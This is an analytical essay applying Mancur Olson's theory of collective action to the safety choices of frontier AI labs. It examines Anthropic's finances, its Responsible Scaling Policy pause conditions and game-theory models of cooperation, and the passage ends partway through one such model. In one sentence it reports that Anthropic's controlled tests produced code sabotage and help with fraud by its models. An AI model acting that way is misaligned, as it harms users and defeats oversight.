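# Olson's group-size theory and the provision of safety by a few frontier AI labs

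## Olson's theory of group size and the AI labs it is applied to

In economics and political science, the theory of collective action deals with how groups whose members want the same thing settle who will provide it. Its best-known version comes from *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the American economist Mancur Olson. Olson argued that members of a large group will not act to further a common interest, even when they all agree on the aim and the means, unless someone compels them or rewards them separately for taking part. Social scientists before him had mostly assumed that people with a common interest would act together. He thought small groups were different in kind because their members can sometimes supply a shared benefit voluntarily, though they usually supply too little of it, and the largest member tends to contribute more than its share.

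A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Only a few exist, so Olson's remarks on small groups are relevant. If one lab makes a grave mistake with a very capable system, the others are likely to suffer too, so whatever lowers the chance of such a mistake helps them all. But testing a model, guarding it, or holding it back takes money and time that some lab has to spend. Olson's theory can support three different forecasts: one leading lab has enough to lose to do the work alone, a few labs can watch each other and hold one another to restraint, or competition for customers prevents both. Olson wrote about unions, farm lobbies, cartels and governments, and few writers on AI use his categories. Applying them to AI labs therefore extends his argument and should not be presented as having his authority.

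### Collective goods and free riding

Olson defines a collective good as one that nobody can feasibly withhold from the rest of a group once any member has it. Exclusion can be infeasible in this sense even when it is physically possible, if it isn't worth the expense. A good is also collective only for a particular group. In his example, a parade is a collective good for everyone in the tall buildings along the route, who can watch it for free, but not for people who have to buy tickets for the stands. Likewise, a tariff is a collective good to the producers who sought it and a harm to their customers. A benefit that reaches every AI lab therefore need not reach anybody else. Even a group of labs that served its common interest perfectly would count only what the labs themselves would lose in a catastrophe, which is less than society would lose.

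The members of a group share an interest in having a collective good, but they have, in Olson's words, "no common interest in paying the cost". Each gets the good whether or not it pays, so each would rather free ride, enjoying the good while leaving its cost to others. Olson's model case is a competitive industry with a great many firms, all of which would like a higher price. Any one of them could help by producing less, but it would lose sales, and the rise in price would be too small to notice and would mostly benefit the others. So every firm expands, the price falls, and all of them earn smaller profits, although no firm has made an error. Olson argues that a lobby, a union or any other large association faces the same problem when it asks for dues.

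In a large group, one member's withdrawal has no noticeable effect on anyone else, so it doesn't lead others to withdraw. Olson therefore rejects the objection that a sensible member would contribute because he would foresee others holding back if he did. The same reasoning, he answers, would prove that prices never fall in a competitive market, since each firm could foresee the fall and decline to start it. Olson does not assume that people want only money, but he argues that caring about a cause is not enough to support a large group. His example is the nation-state, the strongest cause he can find. It has patriotism, often a common culture, and services nobody can do without, yet no major state in modern history has supported itself through voluntary contributions.

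Both answers are about large groups, and they are much weaker in a group of five where each member can see what the other four are doing.

### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Suppose some safety measure is worth 100 to five labs taken together and costs 30, all or nothing. The labs divide the benefit unequally.

| Lab's share of the benefit | Its net gain if it pays the whole 30 | Its net gain if the largest lab pays |
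|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 10 |
| 25 | −5 | 25 |
| 15 | −15 | 15 |
| 12 | −18 | 12 |
| 8 | −22 | 8 |

The first lab has a net gain of 10 even if no other lab helps, so it has reason to go ahead alone. Olson calls this a privileged group, meaning one in which at least one member gains enough to provide some of the good even if it pays the whole cost. The other four labs also benefit. The second lab ends up with 25, while the lab that paid ends up with 10. Olson called this kind of result the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

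If each of the five labs instead receives 20 of the good's total value of 100, none will pay the full cost of 30 alone. Olson calls this an intermediate group, in which no member would provide the good alone but which is small enough for members to notice who contributes. Any two labs could pay 15 each and both be better off by 5, and all five could pay 6 each and be better off by 14. Yet a lab does best when the others pay and it does not. If one of the five stops paying, the cost to each of the others rises from 6 to 7.50, and they may stop as well. The first lab can foresee this, so it may keep paying, or it may gamble that the others will carry on without it. Olson thought the outcome was indeterminate and that game theory might one day help. He was definite that an intermediate group gets nothing without at least tacit coordination.

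A member will pay for the good alone if its share of the group's benefit, F, is greater than C/V, where C is the cost of the good and V is its value to the whole group. Here C/V is 0.3. With equal shares, a group of three passes this test, since each member gets a third of the benefit, and a group of four fails it. When shares are unequal, group size is a much weaker guide. A group of twenty in which one member holds 40 per cent is privileged, while the five equal labs are not. If the measure cost 15 instead of 30, each of the five equal labs would find it worth buying alone.

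Olson notes in a footnote that when several members would each be willing to provide the good alone, each may hold back on the assumption that another will. He doubted that they would all make this mistake permanently. That is reassuring for a good that can arrive late without much loss, but less so for safety if the harm to be prevented happens only once.

The third type is the latent group, which is so large that no one notices or reacts to whether a single member contributes, so no member has a reason to. Such a group acts only when there is a selective incentive, a reward or penalty that depends on whether a member contributed. Olson illustrates this with the American Farm Bureau, a farmers' organisation whose members got first call on the county agent, a government-paid adviser on farming methods. Membership stood at 466,000 in 1921. Then an agreement limited the help that agents could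 give the Bureau, and membership fell to 163,000 by 1933, although the Bureau was by then winning more legislation that farmers liked, which benefited members and non-members alike. Olson says the loss of members' priority with the agents is "almost certainly" the explanation. He does not try to separate its effect from that of the farm depression of the same years, which must have made dues harder to pay, so the case illustrates the mechanism but is not strong proof of it.

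A handful of AI labs is not a latent group, since each lab follows what the others release. Selective incentives, the remedy for latent groups, still matter because an intermediate group that fails to coordinate can fall back on them. Olson uses "coercion" for the negative kind, a punishment that leaves a member worse off than if it had contributed its allotted share. Taxes are his standard example, but the closed shop, where a worker must join the union to keep the job, also qualifies, and he says that private cartels restrict economic freedom when they discipline members who undercut the agreed price. The definition therefore covers a binding contract with penalties as well as a law, though Olson mentions contracts only as a comparison. He writes that a group that votes unanimously for a compulsory rule gives up no more freedom than two people who freely sign a contract. A common rule for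 AI labs, meaning a limit on development that binds every lab equally, could be imposed by either a contract or a law, and neither would count as the voluntary provision that Olson thought possible in some small groups. The penalty would have to exceed a lab's allotted share. In the example of five equal labs, each owes 6, so a fine of 5 would change nothing.

### How much of the good gets provided

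Most safety work comes in degrees, unlike the all-or-nothing good considered so far. Olson insists on separating the question of whether a member gains by providing any of the good from the question of how much it will provide if it does. His rule for the second is that a member keeps providing more until F times the group's marginal benefit equals the marginal cost.

Let T be the amount of safety work. Suppose it is worth 40√T to the labs together, so that each unit helps less than the one before, and costs 5T. The marginal benefit to the group is then 20/√T and the marginal cost is 5. The labs as a group do best where the two are equal, at √T = 4, or T = 16. The work is then worth 160 and costs 80.

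A lab with F = 0.4 counts only its own share of the benefit, so it stops where 0.4 × 20/√T = 5. This gives √T = 1.6 and T = 2.56, about a sixth of the best amount for the group. Even a careful, far-sighted lab would stop there, because 60 per cent of the benefit goes to its rivals and each further unit would cost the lab more than it would get back.

The other labs add nothing to the largest lab's 2.56. A lab with a quarter of the benefit would stop at T = 1 if it acted alone, and since it already benefits from the 2.56, it buys nothing. The group therefore gets only the amount its largest member wants for itself. In this example, that amount is always 16F², so five equal labs with F = 0.2 would together stop at 0.64. The square comes from this particular benefit curve, and another curve would give a different amount, though always one below the group's best. Other things equal, adding members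 lowers the amount because it shrinks the largest F.

The shortfall looks smaller when measured in value. At T = 2.56 the labs together get a benefit of 64 at a cost of 12.8, a surplus of 51.2, compared with 80 at the best amount. They therefore do about a sixth of the best amount of safety work but get nearly two thirds of the attainable gain. This result comes from the assumed benefit curve, in which the first units of safety work do the most good. If only the later units prevent the harm that matters, a privileged group could stop well short of them and still appear to be doing its part.

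The smooth curves also hide the first of Olson's two questions, which is whether the group gets any of the good at all. On these numbers, even a lab with F = 0.08 would buy a little safety if it were alone, because the first small amount is so valuable. Olson thought that real collective goods usually have an initial cost, for an organisation or some indivisible piece of equipment, before anyone gets anything. Suppose that cost is 10 here. Before subtracting it, a lab gains 80F² from buying its preferred amount, which is 12.8 for the lab with 40 per cent, 5 for the lab with 25 per cent and 3.2 for a lab with 20 per cent. The lab with 40 per cent still goes ahead, and still stops at 2.56, but the others drop out. If all five labs had equal shares, none of them would begin. The largest share therefore determines both whether the group gets any safety work and how much it gets.

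To close the gap, Olson says, the members must share the marginal cost in the same proportion as they share the marginal benefit. If the lab with 40 per cent of the benefit pays 40 per cent of the cost of each unit, it compares 0.4 × 20/√T with 0.4 × 5, and now wants T = 16. So does every other lab. Under any other split, some member would pay more at the margin than it gains before the total reaches 16, and would stop there, so a voluntary arrangement can provide too little but not too much. Olson allows that small groups sometimes agree on such a split. His rule describes members who act independently, and he says that his treatment of small groups is too brief to cover all the bargaining within them.

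### Inclusive and exclusive goods

The examples above assume that a lab which pays for safety loses only what it spends. Olson's distinction between two kinds of collective good explains why this is doubtful for companies in the same market.

An inclusive good does not shrink when the group grows. If a trade association wins a tax cut, a firm that joins late benefits without taking anything from the others, so the association welcomes new members. An exclusive good is fixed in amount, so what one member takes, another loses. Olson's example is the higher price that firms get by holding back output. Only so much will sell at that price, and a firm that keeps expanding while the others hold back can take the whole benefit, unless its costs rise steeply as it grows. These firms would therefore like to have fewer competitors. Yet they almost always need every remaining firm to take part, which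 gives each one a reason to hold out for a larger share of the gains. *Type of Goods and Collective Action*, a later paper on the same distinction, calls the two sets of predictions "radically different".

Whether a group is exclusive or inclusive depends on its objective, not its membership. The same firms are an exclusive group when they try to raise their price and an inclusive one when they lobby for a tariff. Olson's example of a group with both traits is the labor union, which preaches working-class solidarity but also writes apprenticeship rules that keep workers out. He remarked that such groups would be interesting to study if space permitted, but did not pursue the subject.

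AI labs look like a group of this mixed sort. Avoiding a catastrophe is an inclusive good for them, at least to a first approximation, because one lab's safety from it does not reduce another's, while customers are an exclusive good. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic's landmark IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed a prospectus for its stock-market listing that warns of misuse, security threats, and systems whose outputs people could take for coercion or deception. The company's own controlled tests have produced code sabotage and help with fraud. The article also describes companies racing to deploy these systems commercially.

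The two goods interfere with each other because much of a lab's safety work uses time and computing power, which the lab also uses to win customers. In the earlier example of five unequal labs, the largest gained 40 for an outlay of 30. If the delay also sends business worth 12 to its rivals, acting leaves it 2 worse off, so it will not act. The labs as a group lose nothing, since the 12 only moves between them and the safety measure's value and cost are unchanged. But the group is no longer privileged. The size of that transfer in practice is probably the most important number in the dispute, and Olson's book, which never works through the mixed case, offers no way to estimate it.

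The distinction between inclusive and exclusive goods also affects how one should read Olson's evidence. Olson thought that most American industries had few enough firms to count as privileged or intermediate groups, and that this explained the political strength of business. Of 1,247 organisations that filed reports under the lobbying law of the time, 825 represented business. Of 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than twenty members. Another scholar found that in almost half of all trade associations, a handful of members bore nearly 50 per cent of the cost. This is fair evidence that a few large firms can organise, although Olson admits that the associations also sold their members services such as statistics and credit references, which would have drawn some of them in anyway. But the firms organised to get tariffs, tax loopholes and friendly regulation, which are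 inclusive goods. Their success is a reason to expect AI labs to cooperate in lobbying, but gives much less reason to expect them to cooperate in holding back their own products.

### The frontier labs and their relative size

Any list of frontier AI labs includes Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini), which El Cronista's *Anthropic Goes Public* names as rivals for the same business customers, developers and users. Meta and xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, also train large general-purpose models, as do Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Whether to count these depends on how close to the frontier a company has to be, and a single release can change the answer.

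Anthropic's finances are now the easiest to see, because in November 2026 it became the first frontier AI developer to list its shares. *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives its revenue as $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. The third quarter alone brought in $16.96 billion, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. By the end of October its annualized revenue had reached $81 billion, up from about $71 billion a month earlier, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*.

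The available figures for computing power measure spending rather than hardware. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, almost four times as much as a year earlier, and a further $5 billion on computing in the third quarter. Its commitments for the coming years are far larger, though the published totals differ, probably because they count different things. *Anthropic's IPO* gives more than $600 billion over a decade with about eight partners, El Cronista cites an analyst's figure of about $865 billion for computing alone, and NDTV Profit reports $900.9 billion in all, half of it due by the end of 2030. Even the lowest total is more than seven years of revenue at the October rate. Anthropic has said that it must pay many of these contracts whether or not it uses the capacity, so slowing down would be expensive.

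Less information is available on the other labs. OpenAI, which Prothom Alo calls Anthropic's closest rival, may list its shares as early as 2027 and has published no comparable prospectus. Google and SpaceX are listed, but AI models are only one of several businesses at each. Anthropic does not clearly lead in number of users. El Cronista reports a billion for Gemini and a similar number each week for ChatGPT. Anthropic's strength is in paying business customers, 11,900 of which each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September.

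None of this measures how far each lab is from the frontier of capability. The closest evidence is El Cronista's report that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old. If customers move to new models that quickly, a lab that fell a generation behind would soon lose its place, and so would a leader that stopped improving its models. So no lab appears to dominate. Anthropic may well lead in business revenue, while Google and OpenAI have at least as wide a reach, and the order seems liable to change within a year.

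Some of the labs also have financial ties to each other. Google has committed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic has committed to spend about $114.5 billion on Google's cloud computing. Google, which competes with Anthropic, is thus also one of its largest shareholders. In Olson's model, a lab that owns part of another also receives part of the other's benefit, which raises its F and makes the group slightly more likely to be privileged. Google also loses less when a customer moves from Gemini to Claude. How much this matters depends on the size of Google's stake in Anthropic, which is surely small compared with its interest in its own products.

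Profit is also not the only thing that enters into F. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have a legal duty to weigh the public good against returns to investors. If its managers take that duty seriously, they will value safety at more than the company's own stake in it and buy more of it. Olson's argument allows for such motives, since it predicts only that a member will stop when the next unit costs more than it is worth to that member, for whatever reason the member values it.

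For a group of property owners who want a tax cut, Olson measured each member's size by the assessed value of its property. The closest equivalent for an AI lab is perhaps its market value, a rough measure of what its owners would lose in a catastrophe. But market value can change quickly. Investors put Anthropic at about $2 trillion in late October and $1.5 trillion a week later. The share sale valued it at $1.5 trillion, counting options and other potential shares, and it was back at $2 trillion on its first day of trading. Olson's test requires that one lab's share of the joint benefit exceed the ratio of the cost of safety to its value for all the labs together, whether or not that lab dominates the market. Company accounts contain neither the share nor the ratio.

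## The view that one leading lab has reason to provide safety alone

An AI catastrophe could destroy the lab that caused it and wipe out its owners' stake. A lab that is worth enough therefore has a reason to pay for safety work regardless of conscience or what its rivals do. If one such lab exists, the labs are what Olson calls a privileged group, and the work gets done even if the others free ride.

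The full argument is hard to find in print, so most of it has to be reconstructed from Olson's theory. Anthropic comes closest to acting on it. In its safety policy that took effect in February 2026, the company promises certain protections whatever its rivals do, but promises to pause alone only if it is well ahead of them. A company considering only its own interest would divide its promises in roughly the same way, although Anthropic gives other reasons for doing so.

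### The sole-provider test

Olson's condition for a sole provider, F > C/V, seems to need the value of safety to all the labs together, which nobody knows. Multiplying both sides by V removes the difficulty, because F × V is simply what the lab itself gains. When the good is a lower chance of catastrophe, a lab pays alone if

Δp × S > C

where Δp is the fall in the probability of catastrophe that the measure brings about, S is the lab's stake (what it would itself lose), and C is what the measure costs it. The rivals' stakes drop out.

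If S is $1.5 trillion, Anthropic's valuation in its share sale, then lowering the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage point, say from 5 per cent to 4.9, is worth $1.5 billion to the lab. That would pay for a large research programme. The true stake is slightly higher, because market value already reflects whatever chance of ruin investors see, but the difference is too small to matter here. Nobody can measure such a small change in risk, so a manager cannot prove that the work pays, but it is not unreasonable to believe that a good programme would achieve it.

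Slowing down is different, because what a lab loses by it grows with the business it has.

| Measure | Cut needed with a stake of $1.5 trillion | Cut needed with a stake of $150 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Research programme costing $1.5 billion | 0.1 point | 1 point |
| Research programme costing $15 billion | 1 point | 10 points |
| Delay costing a tenth of the stake | 10 points | 10 points |

In Olson's theory, a large member provides the good because the cost is the same whichever member provides it, while the member's own benefit grows with its size. This reasoning holds for safety research but not for a delay, because a lab ten times as large also has ten times as much to lose by waiting.

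There is also a limit to how much a lab should give up. Even if a delay removed all the danger, a lab should sacrifice a tenth of the value at stake only if the chance of losing everything was above 10 per cent. A lab that puts the chance at 5 per cent would refuse the delay, while one that puts it at 25 per cent would accept if the delay removed about a third of the danger.

These figures do not yet account for the rivals, who greatly affect Δp. Suppose five labs each run an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that ruins them all, which makes the total just under 10 per cent. If one lab stops altogether, the total falls by less than 2 points, so stopping is worthwhile only if it costs that lab less than 2 per cent of its value. Suppose instead that the lab pays for research that would cut any lab's risk by a tenth, and all five adopt the result. The total falls by about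 0.9 of a point, which is worth some $14 billion to a lab with a stake of $1.5 trillion. Unlike one lab's restraint, research can also lower the risk from rivals' models, provided that the rivals use it.

Self-interest can plausibly justify a lot of safety spending by a leading lab, but it justifies slowing down only when the danger is large and comes mostly from the lab itself.

### What the stake leaves out

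Even where the test favours safety work, a lab would do far less of it than everyone else would want. If a catastrophe killed all eight billion people, and each life were valued at $1 million, well below the figure American regulators use, the loss would be $8,000 trillion, more than 5,000 times the lab's stake. Cutting the risk by 0.1 point is worth $1.5 billion to the lab and $8 trillion to the people it protects, yet the lab would turn the programme down if it cost $2 billion. To justify the delay costing $150 billion, the lab needs a cut of 10 points, but everyone else would come out ahead with a cut of about 0.002 of a point, leaving aside what customers lose by waiting.

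The gap depends on the size of the disaster. On the same valuation of life, the lab's owners would lose far more than the victims in an accident that killed a thousand people and bankrupted the lab. A lab's self-interest is therefore a fair safeguard against accidents just bad enough to ruin it, but a very poor one against the worst accidents.

A company also cannot lose more than it owns, which can make risky choices more attractive to its owners. Imagine a lab that is certain to remain worth 100 if it is careful. If it rushes, it has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 150 and a 20 per cent chance of causing damage of 1,000, which wipes it out. Rushing is worth an expected 120 to the owners, so they prefer it. Including the expected damage of 200, rushing produces an expected loss of 80, but the owners would not pay for most of the damage. The incentive to rush is stronger when a lab is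 in financial trouble, because its owners have little left to lose. Anthropic's fixed computing contracts could put it in that position if its revenue fell short.

A lab's market value understates what its leaders personally have at risk, because they would also die in the worst catastrophes and presumably value their lives more than their shares. But they may also expect large personal gains from getting to very powerful AI first, and it is hard to say which matters more to them.

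The gap is smaller for ordinary failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving customers bad legal advice. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single provider that sells access to its AI model to several competing firms. The provider's safety training benefits all of the firms, while a firm's own training benefits only that firm. In the paper's main analysis, only the firms bear the cost of accidents, but the provider still has a reason to invest because a safer model is worth more to the firms and it can bargain for part of that gain in its fees. It may still invest less than would maximise the industry's profits, since it doesn't collect the whole gain.

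This is close to Olson's sole provider, who supplies some of the good but too little. However, Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and a provider with no competitor loses no customers by being slow. The result therefore supports the view that a lab will spend money on safety, but it has little bearing on whether a lab will hold back its models.

### Anthropic's pause condition

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in 2023. Under the policy's if-then commitments, if a model reached a given level of capability, the company had to have a given set of safeguards in place or pause development and deployment. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the promise always had an exception. At first this covered only an "extreme emergency". From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards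 if another developer was about to reach the same level without equivalent ones.

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the recommendations. It promises to pause alone only when it leads, meaning that it has a "highly capable" model or is about to have one, and there is "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". In that case, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

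A "highly capable" model is one that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields where fast progress could upset the global balance of power. For now Anthropic tests this only for AI research, by asking whether the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

Anthropic also promises to delay in one case where it does not lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument for the model's safety, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions and delay until it can. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

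Anthropic has not promised to pause in the situation between these cases, a close race in which at least one serious rival is careless. Judging by their revenue and reach, the labs are in a close race now, though it may not stay close until a highly capable model arrives. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, Anthropic adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that its promises do not cover. When it first made a similar change in April, Anthropic (2026) called it a clarification that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Any company has that freedom, so the July sentence is evidence of intent but adds no obligation.

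### The company's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main reason is what it calls a collective action problem. If one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others went ahead, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In the test's terms, a lone pause would have a Δp near zero or negative.

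Cost is another reason. In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) says that it managed its current safeguards against chemical and biological misuse alone and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". It still promises these safeguards unconditionally, but expects those for more capable models to be much harder. The research organisation RAND has called a security standard meant to stop the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has moved a less extreme RAND standard, for protecting a model against theft by states, from its promises to its recommendations.

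In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay written in his own name after he led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, Karnofsky (2026) says he sees no plausible way to meet this standard within about two years except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar. He thinks some companies close behind the frontier "would see any unilateral pause or slowdown as an opportunity rather than a warning". He doesn't believe a policy of this sort will make any frontier lab slow down significantly on its own, and says a voluntary pause was never among his main hopes for such policies. He allows that a few developers far ahead of all the others might slow down somewhat.

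A pause might still do good by alarming other people into acting, which would make Δp larger than the lab's own share of the risk. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, think a pause would have been a credible signal and could have helped solve the collective action problem. Karnofsky doubts this because the evidence of risk is so unclear. Anthropic turned on its stronger biological safeguards in May 2025 when it could no longer show convincingly that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks pausing on such evidence would look like crying wolf, though he accepts that pausing to raise the alarm might someday be the best option.

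Many critics object less to the reasoning behind the change than to the broken expectation. One reader who replied under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says Anthropic employees told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Another says the change broke a meaningful promise on which people had based career decisions. Karnofsky answers that he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. Critics also say the policy was never a commitment if the company could rewrite it at any time. The essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the change as Anthropic "abandoning its experiment" in voluntary self-government. It argues that Anthropic should stop scaling and publicly call for a pause, but that stopping because of the old policy would only have looked like self-sabotage.

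The old promise did affect the test, because it attached a penalty to going ahead. Williams and Freund say that it raised the reputational stakes of releasing a model without adequate safeguards. Olson would call this penalty a selective incentive, though the company imposed it on itself. It would have had to be very large to work. In the example of five labs, stopping is worth less than $30 billion to a lab with a stake of $1.5 trillion. If stopping costs $150 billion, the penalty for not stopping would have to be equivalent to at least $120 billion. Anthropic could also escape the penalty by changing the policy and accepting any loss of trust that followed. Investors valued the company at $1.5 trillion later the same year, so the loss of trust cannot have been ruinous, at least among investors.

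Williams and Freund eventually took a favourable view on balance, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise Anthropic would not keep. They already thought a pause unlikely. But they worry that other companies will use Anthropic as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, without adopting the regular public risk reports that Anthropic added in exchange.

### Whether a lead is Olson's large gain

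Anthropic's policy resembles Olson's account in that the company would pause alone only under favourable conditions. But the favourable condition for Anthropic is a lead over its rivals, whereas Olson's large member provides the good because it receives a large share of the benefit. The policy would require a pause if Anthropic were worth $50 billion and two years ahead, but not if it were worth $5 trillion and had a careless rival one month behind.

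A lead lowers C, because customers have nowhere better to go while the leader waits. If a delay costs 1 per cent of the lab's value instead of 10, the cut in risk needed to justify it falls from 10 percentage points to 1. A lead also raises Δp. When nobody else has a highly capable model or will have one soon, nearly all the danger from such models comes from the leader, so its delay can remove most of that danger for a time. The promise lapses once the lead is gone, so any lasting benefit depends on what the lab learns before then about making the model safe.

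Anthropic's explanation also differs from Olson's. In Olson's theory, group members hold back because most of the benefit of contributing would go to others. Anthropic says that pausing alone in a close race would do little good for anybody. If that is right, a lab would keep going even if it cared about everyone as much as its own shareholders. The labs are then more like Olson's firms trying to hold up a price, where one holdout can undo the restraint of the rest.

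It is hard to tell from outside whether this is the company's real reason, because its commercial interest favors the same choice. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or a board vote before it releases models above a certain capability. These measures would cost little and do not depend on rivals, so their absence is some evidence that the company was not held back only by the futility of acting alone. Karnofsky's general answer is that rigid promises often turn out to bind a company to the wrong thing, but this is less persuasive for a spending floor than for a detailed list of safeguards.

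The condition may also be hard to meet. Anthropic must have clear evidence that its rivals will not soon build certain models, and it concedes that it will often know too little to be sure and will have to use its judgement. Doubt about its lead therefore releases it from the promise. Karnofsky says that under the old policy he felt enormous pressure to declare that models fell short of the dangerous thresholds, because crossing one could have forced a pause, although he thinks the company made no unreasonable calls. Under the new policy, the company could likewise avoid a pause by judging that a rival is close behind.

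## The view that a few labs can hold one another to restraint

A lab that would lose by slowing down alone may still gain by slowing down together with its rivals. Members of what Olson called an intermediate group are in this position. The case for optimism is that there are few enough frontier labs for each to follow what the others release and make its own restraint depend on theirs. A lab that stopped holding back would then lose the others' restraint too, so it will continue if that loss would outweigh the gain from a head start. The argument does not assume that any lab is generous or dominant.

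Olson called the outcome in such a group indeterminate. Later theorists narrowed it down by asking how many members must act before acting is worthwhile, and what would stop them from dropping out.

### The smallest coalition that gains

Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, analysed choices like that of ice-hockey players who are willing to wear helmets if everybody has to, but not alone. For a group facing such a choice, he defined k as the size of the smallest coalition whose members are better off cooperating than if nobody cooperated, even when everyone outside the coalition free-rides. The free riders do better still, and the members may resent them.

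In the earlier example of five labs that each get 20 from a safety measure costing 30, one lab would lose by acting alone and any two would gain, so k is 2. According to the student notes in Wikisum's *Hardin*, whose compiler does not vouch for them, the political theorist Russell Hardin argued in *Collective Action* (1982) that a group's prospects depend on k, not on its total size, and classed a group as intermediate when k is only slightly above one. By that standard, fifty labs that each got 20 from the measure would be as well placed as five. Olson was optimistic about small groups for a different reason, which is that their members can watch one another, as fifty labs probably could not.

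The size of k depends on the measure. Schelling contrasts whalers who want a lighthouse with whalers who want to ration their catch. A few whalers can share the cost of a lighthouse and break even, however many others use it. If some whalers ration their catch, other boats can take the whales they leave, and if there are enough of those boats, the whalers who ration gain nothing, however many they are. Schelling was not writing about AI, but safety research that every lab can use resembles the lighthouse, and delaying a model resembles rationing.

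In the earlier example, five labs each run an independent 2 per cent chance of ruining them all. If a pause costs a lab 5 per cent of its value, two labs would lose by pausing together, because the danger would fall by only 3.7 percentage points. Three labs would each gain slightly, because the danger would fall by 5.6 points, so k, the smallest number of labs that gain by pausing together, is 3. If a pause cost 10 per cent, even all five would lose by it, because the whole danger is slightly less than 10 per cent. The cost to each lab would probably fall as more labs paused, though, because fewer would remain to take their customers.

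### Why voluntary agreements tend to stay small

Even though two labs would gain by acting together, perhaps no two will. These are the possible coalitions for the measure costing 30.

| Labs that pay | Cost to each | Net gain of a lab that pays | Net gain of a lab that stays out | If one payer leaves, do the rest still gain by going on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 14 | none stays out | Yes |
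| 4 | 7.50 | 12.50 | 20 | Yes |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 20 | Yes |
| 2 | 15 | 5 | 20 | No |

When all five labs pay, any one of them can leave and collect 20 instead of 14, because the other four still gain by continuing to pay. The four could threaten to stop, but each would lose 12.50 by doing so, and the lab that left knows this. The same holds with four payers or three. With two, the measure ends if either leaves, so each has a reason to stay. But any two of the five labs could fund the measure, and every lab would prefer to leave that to two others.

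David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each can see that if he fails in his part, the result is "the abandoning the whole project". Among a thousand neighbours, however, everyone looks for a pretext to leave the work to others. According to the encyclopedia entry *The Free Rider Problem*, the difficulty is that the coalition doing the work cannot punish free riders by stopping without harming itself.

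States that sign treaties have the same problem, because no court above them can make them keep their word. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) models this problem in two ways. In one model, the number of signatories, the terms of the treaty and the behaviour of non-signatories are determined jointly. In the other, countries deal with each other repeatedly and can punish one another. Barrett concluded from both models that when many countries share a resource, treaties improve little on what those countries would do anyway.

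In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) proved a version of Olson's claim that only a small group can sustain full cooperation. Standard results on repeated games show that sufficiently patient players can cooperate in a group of any size by threatening to punish defectors, which seems to contradict Olson. Barrett adds the condition that the punishers must not prefer to skip the punishment when the time comes. In a large group they would prefer to skip it, because withdrawing their own cooperation to punish one defector hurts all of them.

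Barrett finds that three countries are too many for some problems and 200 are few enough for others, but large groups hold together only when they have little to gain. For example, if the labs' measure were worth 35 in total instead of 100, each lab would get 7. Four labs would together get 28, less than the cost of 30, so all five would have to pay, and each would end up ahead by 1. The coalition of five would be stable, because no lab could leave without ending the measure, but it would earn the labs only 5 in total. When the measure is worth 100, a coalition of five could earn them 70, but it falls apart.

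Barrett warns against applying his theory to firms carelessly. Firms can sign contracts that courts enforce where the law lets them cooperate, but they may be unable to negotiate openly where it doesn't. His result applies to labs only to the extent that they rely on watching one another.

Another reason for caution is that members in these models either cooperate or do not, while a lab can change its speed from month to month and react to its rivals. That flexibility might make restraint easier to sustain.

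### Two firms and a safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when profit-seeking AI firms would slow down without a government making them. The question comes from a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the industry should pace frontier development so that safety research and institutions have time to catch up.

In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, and the frontier is the capability of the leading firm. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of institutional preparedness, rises at a constant rate g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier passes it, a disaster can happen at any moment, at a rate (the hazard) that never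 falls, and may rise, as the frontier gets further ahead. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A pause does not remove the danger at once, because existing models remain above the threshold until the threshold catches up.

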